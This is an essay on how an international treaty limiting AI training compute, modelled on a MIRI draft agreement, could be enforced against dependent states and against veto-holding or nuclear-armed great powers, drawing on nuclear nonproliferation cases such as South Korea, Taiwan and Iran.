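# Enforcing AI limits on great powers and on small states

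## What an AI treaty limits, and which states could break it

An international treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would oblige each state to keep AI development in its territory, by companies and by the government itself, below an agreed level. Most people who propose such treaties fear that AI far more capable than humans would escape human control. Some worry more that the first country to build it could dominate all the others. No treaty of this kind is in force. If one were, other states would need a way to make a reluctant government comply, and their options would depend on the government. One that buys its chips abroad and relies on an ally for protection has a lot to lose, but it is much harder to say what would make a government comply if it has nuclear weapons, a veto in the United Nations Security Council and its own chip factories.

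### The limits in the MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues worry about what models can do, but the MIRI draft agreement mostly limits the amount of computation used to train them, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Inspectors can, however, count the operations used in training.

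The draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. States must ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report it beforehand, give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. The developer must then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can try to limit how much people improve them.

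Scher and colleagues set the main limit on training computation low because they do not claim to know where the danger begins, and they want a margin in case better algorithms get more out of the same computation. The limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

A limit on training does little if developers can train in secret, so the draft also restricts chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States get 120 days to find their clusters and move them into such facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a developer who stays under the chip limit can hardly finish a banned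 run in any useful time.

The draft also restricts research. This is its most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little more than four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce what takes 10^24 today. The ceilings would have to keep dropping until they covered ordinary computers.

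An Executive Council of the United States and China, acting by consensus, governs all this at first. (MIRI has also published another version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same ceilings and a council of fifteen states.)

### Why verification is not enough

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a set of tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip could also report its location, using the time its signals take to reach servers around the world. It is harder to know what the chips are doing. In one method, the operator records all the chips' work, and inspectors re-run a sample of it and check that the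 unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. Most of these methods still needed years of development in 2024, though Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Enforcement means making a violator lose more than it gains, or physically stopping the violation. Scher and Thiergart expressly exclude it from their study, which is reasonable because it is a different problem that better cameras or chips will not solve.

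Perfect verification would expose secret cheating, but it would not stop a state from announcing that it was leaving the treaty, sending the inspectors home and immediately starting a banned training run. Something similar has happened with nuclear weapons. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, their draft relies first on export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and then on whatever means states have to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the banned work.

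Other states may have little time to respond to a violation. The draft treaty lets existing chips keep running because people want to go on using the AI they have. A government that withdrew would therefore already own the equipment for a breakout, an advance past the treaty's limits to gain a decisive lead. Scrapping the chips and factories might make a breakout take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose the more permissive design. That shortens the response window, the period in which other states can act before the violator's gain becomes irreversible.

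### When a state has reason to comply

Take a government that would like to break the limits. Ordinary expected-cost reasoning suggests that it will comply anyway when

p × r × L > G

where p is the probability that others detect the violation in time, r is the probability that they then act, L is the loss they inflict if they do, and G is what the government expects to gain by violating. The MIRI draft agreement contains no such formula, and real governments do not calculate this neatly. Still, the inequality is useful, because people who ask whether a treaty "has teeth" are usually asking about L, and L is often not where the trouble lies.

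The definition of p includes the words "in time" because if inspectors find a secret data centre a month after the response window has closed, the discovery comes too late to be useful.

The value of r depends on how much the other states care, how far they trust each other and how much acting would hurt them. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and a military strike could start a war, so r tends to fall as L rises. A government can easily believe that its neighbours will raise tariffs but may reasonably doubt that they will bomb it. Treaty drafters therefore cannot make up for weak resolve by writing in a harsher punishment.

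L covers everything from lost trade to wrecked data centres. (Sabotage that succeeds before a training run ends also reduces G, since the gain never arrives.)

People disagree most about G. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that shared this view would put G below zero, and nobody would need to deter it. Much of their optimism about the treaty depends on leaders coming to share this view. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see superintelligence as an enormous prize, and one that suspects its rival of cheating will face the worse prospect of coming second. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face this choice between trusting the agreement and breaking it themselves. Poor verification therefore lowers p and also raises G by making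 each side afraid of the other.

Because the first three terms are multiplied, one very small term makes the product small. An open violation shows this most clearly. The violator's own announcement sets p to one, so the only remaining question is whether r × L exceeds G.

### Where the computing is

Technically breaking the treaty would be cheap. At the 2025 price, a thousand H100s cost around $31 million, and at half their rated speed they would pass 10^24 operations in under a month. Almost any government and many companies could afford that. But the resulting model would have used no more computation than models anyone could download in 2025, so it would hardly give them a decisive lead. For a large G, a state needs far more chips, and only a few places have that many.

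In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report based on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Training is even more concentrated. According to Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China now account for nearly all the computation that goes into frontier models, the most capable ones.

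A separate calculation also puts China's share of the world's computing at around a tenth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has computing equal to 4.6 million H100s, including what it rents abroad. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives figures from Epoch that imply a world total of about 44 million. Both estimates of China's share involve guesswork, though. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds. Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its middle value, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing China had. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, and inspectors would need a much more precise count.

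Companies can also control chips located in other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of their data centres are abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that Chinese firms get roughly a fifth of their computing by renting it abroad.

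A country can have a small share of the chips and still be close behind the leader. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models lag by only about six and a half months. All these numbers will soon be out of date, because the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

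### Four sources of strength

Computing power is one of several things that make a state hard to coerce. A permanent seat on the Security Council lets a state block collective action, and nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack. A state may also control a supply that other countries' AI industries need. Taiwan is the most obvious example, since a single foundry there makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects ASML to be the tightest constraint on AI computing by 2030. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

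The table sorts ten cases by these four strengths. Some entries are judgement calls, especially in the third column, where "no" means too little to matter at the frontier.

| State | Security Council veto | Nuclear weapons | Own frontier computing | Control of a vital supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, by far the most | Yes: design of leading AI chips |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, a distant second | Yes: rare earths |
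| Russia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | No | No |
| North Korea | No | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Yes: manufacture of advanced chips |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | Yes: chipmaking machines |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | In part, on imported chips | No |
| Small state with neither chips nor arms | No | No | No | No |

These strengths work in different ways. A veto lowers r for measures that need Security Council approval, though states can still act outside the Council. Nuclear weapons lower r for military action. A large stock of chips raises G by putting a decisive lead within reach, and it also weakens the effect of an embargo, which cannot touch chips already delivered. A state that controls a vital supply can lower r by threatening to cut off whoever punishes it. As the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen ended without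 an extension of the US-China trade truce, Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* described both countries as already probing each other's supply chains for weaknesses, from chipmaking tools to rare earths.

The states in the table do not divide neatly into great and small. Russia and France have vetoes and nuclear warheads, but would have to get the computing power for a breakout from elsewhere. North Korea has warheads but little else. Taiwan could stall nearly every AI programme in the world, but it depends on American protection and is not a member of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues would include it through a special arrangement, like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections. The United Arab Emirates has few computing clusters, but very powerful ones, according to Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*. Its foreign suppliers can refuse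 to sell it the next generation of chips.

In an AI treaty, a great power is a state that has a veto or nuclear weapons and enough industry to build frontier AI. In practice, that mainly means the United States and China. A dependent state is one that relies on others for its chips, cloud services, trade or security. A country can be both. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, though the United States itself depends on Taiwanese chip manufacturing and Chinese rare earths.

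An agreement between the United States and China would also have to be enforced in other countries. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, they guess that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

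## How dependent states can be made to comply

Other states can put a great deal of pressure on a government that buys its chips abroad before they consider bombing it. The mildest step is to stop selling it chips and the machines that make them. This is the main plan of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, for states that refuse to join. Very few companies can make the necessary parts. For example, two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. The team thinks that if a coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art hardware.

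An embargo has gaps. It does not remove the chips a country already owns, although these gradually break down and become obsolete. Smugglers get around it, as they already do for buyers in China. It also needs the suppliers to agree, because a buyer refused by one will try another. Researchers short of chips can still look for algorithms that need fewer. The team says that a country with little computing would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. That may be optimistic if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, though a few isolated researchers would be unlikely to keep up with the whole field.

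A country without chips can rent them from a cloud provider. Cutting off a cloud customer is quicker than an embargo, because the provider still has the hardware and only needs to close the account. But the provider must know who the customer is, and a government can rent through a front company in another country. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check how the chips in members' data centres are used, whoever is paying for them. They would have no such access in countries outside the treaty.

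Trade and financial sanctions can hurt even a country that does not care about chips. The team would add import bans on AI services from countries outside the treaty, partly to stop those countries' companies from undercutting competitors that obey the rules. These measures work only if the countries imposing them account for a large share of the target's trade. If another big economy keeps buying its exports, the target may be able to bear the loss.

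Governments can also punish the helpers. The United States has threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they deal with Iran. In 2020 it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and Huawei's Taiwanese supplier stopped taking its orders. The draft treaty would require members to forbid their citizens and companies to support banned research anywhere in the world with money, teaching or equipment. The aim is for researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move abroad. Such measures work well against a small bank or a single engineer but are much harder to use on a country whose economy is large enough to retaliate.

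A tougher option is to seize goods in transit. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya was already negotiating over its weapons programmes and renounced them two months later. Authorities need to know which ship to stop, and AI chips are harder to spot than centrifuges. Sixteen H100 chips would fit in the boot of a car, although a frontier project would need tens of thousands.

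Military strikes are the last step in the escalation the team describes, which starts with sanctions, moves to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware, and in extreme cases ends with destroying it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts even war if a determined state will not stop otherwise. A strike requires knowing where the chips are. Large data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city, but a government that expects an attack can spread its chips out or put them underground.

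### What the nuclear record shows about dependence

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on whether such pressure works, because the United States has spent decades trying to keep friendly states from building them. Bell (2023) counts West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their programmes.

Sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme that was already under way, but the threat of them may keep dependent states from starting one. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that a leader who depends on the United States and expects sanctions will not start a programme. No sanctions are then imposed, so the record of past sanctions leaves these successes out. The leaders who start anyway are mostly those with little to lose, which means that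 sanctions fall on the governments least likely to give in.

Nicholas Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, reports that states dependent on the United States for their economy and security have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He concludes that the effect accounts for much of the worldwide decline in new nuclear weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) adds that the United States had not needed to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear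 weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

Another possible explanation is that countries under American protection have less need of a bomb. Miller partly answers this by noting that many of them already had that protection in the 1950s and 1960s, when the threat of sanctions was weaker. But the main nuclear exporters also began to agree on rules for sensitive sales in 1975, so some countries may have stayed out because they could no longer buy the equipment. The statistics alone probably cannot separate the effect of the sanctions threat from that of the export rules. The distinction matters less for an AI treaty, because its members would both refuse to sell chips and threaten sanctions.

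The effect also depends on what leaders believe. Cleary writes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that countries are most likely to give up making nuclear fuel when they regard their relationship with the United States as vital and think that fuel-making would endanger it. South Korea and Taiwan both began working toward a bomb before they had reason to take that danger seriously. These dependent states therefore had to be made to reverse course, which is harder than deterring them from the start.

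### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. Park Chung-hee, the country's military ruler, concluded that the Americans might one day abandon him and launched a secret nuclear weapons programme. By late 1974 American officials had learned that he wanted bombs by 1977, though their own estimate was 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017), an account based on declassified documents.

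Park planned to get the plutonium he needed from a reprocessing plant that a French company had agreed to sell him. The South Koreans said the plant was for research and too small for weapons. An American official told their ambassador that in a year of continuous operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted the point was "devastating", but in October 1975 his government still refused to cancel the purchase.

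The American response was cautious. White House staff had already proposed telling the South Koreans that because of the plant they could lose a loan for their second American-built power reactor, as Lodal and Elliott wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. In November *Korean Reprocessing*, by the State Department officials Habib and Lord (1975), recommended warning Park's government that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits. The two officials thought that the South Koreans were partly bluffing and expected Washington to back down. They also proposed to keep honouring existing fuel contracts and not to threaten the alliance itself.

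That restraint makes sense because Park wanted the bomb out of fear that the United States would abandon South Korea. A threat to withdraw the remaining American troops would have been the most painful one available, but it would also have confirmed that fear. In the deterrence condition, it would have raised both L, the loss from punishment, and G, the gain from building the bomb.

Habib and Lord also saw that the United States had less leverage if South Korea could buy its nuclear technology elsewhere. But a French representative said that there was little money in reprocessing plants and that his government would accept a cancellation if the French company got its costs back. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, made the sale conditional on Park's giving up the reprocessing plant. He gave the assurance in January 1976, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going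 Nuclear* (2023) reports that the reactor sale went ahead the next day. Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that they had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

*Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) describes South Korean documents showing that Park dropped his plans in early 1976, but the CIA thought he kept the weapons programme going until December. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* summarises the CIA's account, in which he then suspended the programme under immense American pressure. Even so, the pressure worked within about two years of the first warnings, without sanctions or force.

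### Taiwan

Taiwan depended on the United States at least as heavily, and it took much longer to stop. In 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan meant to be able to build a bomb. Taiwan had just bought a Canadian research reactor that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) mostly show Taiwan promising restraint and American officials then discovering more suspect nuclear work.

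In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister said that his government had definitely dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. Three years later the Americans had conclusive evidence of a secret effort to get reprocessing technology, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop. Within months the Americans learned that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch supplier. Then an inspector, most likely from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found an unmonitored exit from the pond that held used fuel from the institute's reactor. In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and avoid any work that Washington considered useful for a bomb. Chiang accepted. The next year an American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme at a military institute.

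Chiang complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." He was right, and Taiwan's dependence made that treatment possible. American teams could visit his laboratories and tell his scientists what to work on, but they could not make the scientists lose interest in nuclear weapons. American policy was also not always consistent with its aim. In January 1979, soon after Washington had recognised Beijing and given notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, a senior Taiwanese official argued that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer."

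The United States confronted Taiwan again in 1988. The CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear institute, and in January the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family while on holiday. American officials then found that Taiwan had broken the earlier agreements by having a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. The Reagan administration made it dismantle the hot cell and permanently shut down the reactor.

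American pressure kept Taiwan from building a nuclear bomb. Taiwan had stood to lose a great deal from the start (high L), but that wasn't enough by itself. The United States also had to raise the chance of detection (p) with inspectors and spies for fifteen years. A dependent state's signature on an AI treaty therefore probably won't be enough to ensure that it complies.

### Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted intrusive inspections and strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions partly worked even though Iran has not depended on American trade or protection since its revolution in 1979, and is the sort of insulated state on which Miller would expect them to fail.

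The United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, even though evidence showed that Iran was complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that this damaged sanctions as a policy tool. The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it expects to escape them by behaving well. Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions until the invasion of 2003. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes, and eight years later NATO helped to overthrow him. A leader looking at these cases could reasonably conclude that complying is not much safer than refusing.

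After the American withdrawal, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of the 60% uranium. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 settlement to restore United Nations sanctions without risking a veto. Russia and China called the move invalid. The conflict was still unsettled in September 2026, when a CNAS market commentary mentioned diplomacy around a war between the United States and Iran, with oil just under $100 a barrel.

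The June 2025 strike damaged Iran's enrichment plants and delayed any Iranian weapon, but inspectors lost their access as a result. A strike can reduce what a government gains from its present programme and make the next one harder to detect. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore seems too generous in citing the strike as evidence that this kind of enforcement has worked before. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise cites Iran and North Korea as good examples of how to treat states that defy such norms, although North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

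### The United Arab Emirates and American chips

Nobody has yet tried to enforce a limit on AI development against a dependent state. The nearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which has money and cheap energy and strongly wants to be an AI power, but has to import its chips. The United States has used access to those chips to pull G42, the country's main AI company, away from China. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

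The conditions grew along with the number of chips. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which American companies would help to run. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones so that chips would not be diverted to third countries. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that it met security and reporting requirements.

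Miller's mechanism worked here without anyone imposing a sanction. G42 gave up one supplier because it needed the other more. Still, the conditions mostly concern who gets the chips, while an AI treaty would have to control what the Emirates itself does with them. Washington also wants these sales, which makes a threat to stop them less believable. Its leverage over each chip also drops after delivery. Even if they were no faster than H100s, 35,000 chips could pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than a day. Washington would still have control over software, repairs and the next generation of chips, as well as whatever American staff on the site can see or switch off.

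### Putting numbers on a dependent state

The deterrence condition from the previous section, p × r × L > G, shows how these cases differ. The example below is a rich state that imports all its chips. The numbers are invented, and losses and gains are in billions of dollars.

| Situation | p (detected in time) | r (others act) | L (loss) | p × r × L | G (gain) | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
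| Suppliers united, chips in known places | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 | 28.8 | 20 | Yes |
| A rival patron offers trade and protection | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 20 | No |
| Large hidden cluster of smuggled chips | 0.25 | 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 20 | No |
| Smuggling, but an embargo keeps the cluster small | 0.25 | 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 5 | Yes |

If suppliers are united, inspectors need only about a 42% chance of catching a violation in time, since 20 / (0.8 × 60) is roughly 0.42. A rival patron does far more harm than a moderate fall in p, because it reduces both the loss and the chance that anyone will inflict it. The last row shows why refusing chips is so useful. An embargo reduces what the state could gain by attempting a breakout, while the other measures mainly punish or interrupt one.

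Miller's point about Iraq and Libya needs one more term. Suppose that the government expects to suffer the same loss with probability q even if it complies. Violating then adds only p × r − q to its risk, so it complies when

(p × r − q) × L > G

If q is 0.3, the left side in the first row falls from 28.8 to 10.8, and the state that used to comply now has reason to cheat. This happens with the same inspectors and sanctions, because the state cannot trust the coalition to stop punishing it.

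### Whether the United States and China could bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China, if it were very worried about superintelligence, could bring all other potential AI developers into the treaty or suppress their work enough that it posed no threat. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. Access to computing for permitted uses and promises of security would attract others, and those that still refused would face sanctions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that richer members should share the costs of monitoring, which burden small countries most.

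The cases support much of this. A joint coalition would remove the most likely rival patron, and with it most of the danger in the second row of the table. South Korea gave way after the United States, Canada and France had taken a common position. The Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology, and under a joint embargo they would have access to neither. Even Iran would have been in a much weaker position if China had stopped buying its oil.

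I am less confident that pressure would work quickly enough. In 1974, American officials thought South Korea was six years from a bomb, and stopping its programme took two. Taiwan's programme moved so slowly that several attempts to end it could fail without Taiwan getting a bomb. If the next AI developer is only a couple of years behind, as Scher and colleagues guess, a coalition that needed fifteen years of promises and inspections to secure compliance would be far too late, unless it controlled the chips before the dispute began.

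The coalition would also have to stay united even though each member had clients of its own. France asked for compensation before it would give up the sale of a single plant. China might be just as reluctant to punish a friendly government, and the United States might be just as reluctant to cut off a customer worth billions. So the claim is plausible for states that import their chips and have no nuclear weapons, if the two leading powers agree and act early.

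## Why the same measures fail against veto-holders and nuclear-armed states

Even if the United States and China could bring most other countries into an AI treaty, they would still have to keep each other in it. If one of them openly began a banned training run, other states could try the same embargoes, sanctions and strikes they would use against a small state. But the violator could veto some of these measures in the Security Council or under the treaty's own rules, and the rest would risk economic retaliation or nuclear war. Russia, India and North Korea have only some of these protections, so it helps to consider them separately.

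### The Security Council veto

Under the United Nations Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against is a veto. Only the Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, and only the Council can authorise force except in self-defence. The United States or China could therefore veto either measure against itself.

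The Charter's one exception to the veto is that a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It need not abstain from decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. This rule was a compromise made when the great powers were planning the United Nations. The American and British governments wanted a state to abstain from any vote on its own dispute, even on enforcement, while the Soviet government wanted no such limit. Under the rule, China might have to abstain from a vote to investigate its data centres, but it could veto any penalty that followed.

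Security Council members are supposed to abstain from voting on disputes to which they are parties, but even this modest rule has fallen out of use. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that it applies only if the decision is substantive, falls under Chapter VI or a related provision on regional bodies, and concerns a dispute to which a Council member is a party. A reluctant member can contest any of these points. Only six countries have ever abstained in line with the rule, most recently Argentina in 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine in 2014, the Council did not even discuss whether Russia should have abstained. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* calls abstention obligatory in theory but voluntary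 in practice.

A court judgment doesn't get around the veto either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels against Nicaragua's government and mining the country's harbours. The Charter allows the winner of a case to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did so. That October eleven members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain was little help, because the provision on enforcing judgments is outside Chapter VI. The United States never paid the reparations the Court had found it owed, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the case.

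Other states cannot abolish the veto on their own, because an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it.

When a veto blocks the Security Council from acting, states can go to the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly can discuss threats to peace and make recommendations, but it must refer any question that requires action to the Council. In 1950 the Assembly passed a resolution called Uniting for Peace, which lets it recommend collective measures when a veto has blocked the Council. The next year it recommended an arms and oil embargo against the People's Republic of China, at a time when the government in Taiwan held China's UN seat. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural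 vote, which Russia could not veto. In the Assembly, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

If a great power broke an AI treaty, the Assembly could similarly recommend that nobody sell it chips. The recommendation would not be binding, but it might help a government that already wanted to stop selling and needed political cover.

Still, the veto alone gives a violator little protection. The United States, the European Union and Japan all imposed sanctions on Russia without the Council's permission, and American restrictions on selling AI chips to China have never depended on a UN vote. A veto does stop the Council from authorizing force and from requiring sanctions by countries that would rather keep trading. A coalition that controlled the chip supply could manage without the power to bind those countries, at least for a while.

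### How the treaty's own council would vote

The MIRI draft agreement repeats the Security Council's rules in an even stricter form, though a new treaty does not have to. Its Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, appoints the head of the treaty's technical body, can overrule that body, and must approve every challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). Because the council decides by consensus, China could not have a suspicious building in Nevada inspected unless the United States agreed.

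None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a member to stand aside when the Council considers that member's own conduct. Even if the United States agreed to the inspection, it would also have to approve the individual inspectors. It could probably also block action after an inspection. The Council can rule that a party has violated the treaty, make it give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, but the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. It doesn't define that word, so a lawyer might argue that a ruling on a violation is reactive and needs less than consensus, though it is hard to see what that would mean on a Council with only two members.

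The mutual veto is surprising because Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within twelve hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. (No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power.) In a council of two, though, if the accused stood aside, the accuser would decide alone, so each power could in effect inspect the other on demand. That may well be better than a mutual veto, but either member could block the change because the Council also has to agree on amendments.

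The veto does less damage than it first appears, because routine monitoring at declared data centres is continuous and needs no vote. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, and each also uses its own intelligence services for verification. If the United States refused a challenge inspection, China would draw its own conclusions. A party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may also take "protective actions" against it, up to military strikes, without asking the Council first. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but the power that took them could presumably block any finding against itself.

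Scher and colleagues write that decision-making power in their draft agreement reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities", and that strong states will join only if the agreement serves their interests. The permanent members of the UN Security Council insisted on a veto in 1945 for much the same reason. The Executive Council could therefore discipline other states if the United States and China agreed, but it could not discipline either of those two.

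### Economic retaliation

A violator's trading partners can sanction it without a vote, but they have to consider how it will retaliate. In the 2025 trade war, for example, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them in April, after the United States announced steep new tariffs. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week. In May both governments cut their tariffs sharply.

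A second round that autumn involved the kind of export control an AI treaty would rely on. At the end of September the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on the list, which would have closed a common way around American technology controls. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth rules, which covered some goods made abroad with only traces of Chinese material. Three weeks later the two presidents met in South Korea, and both countries suspended their new rules for a year. The United States gave up a technology control for that year even though it faced neither a Security Council veto nor a military threat.

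China can also single out the weaker members of a coalition. That same autumn the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars, because it feared the owner was moving the company's technology out of Europe. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended the order giving it control in November. It could in principle have threatened to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines in return, but it didn't.

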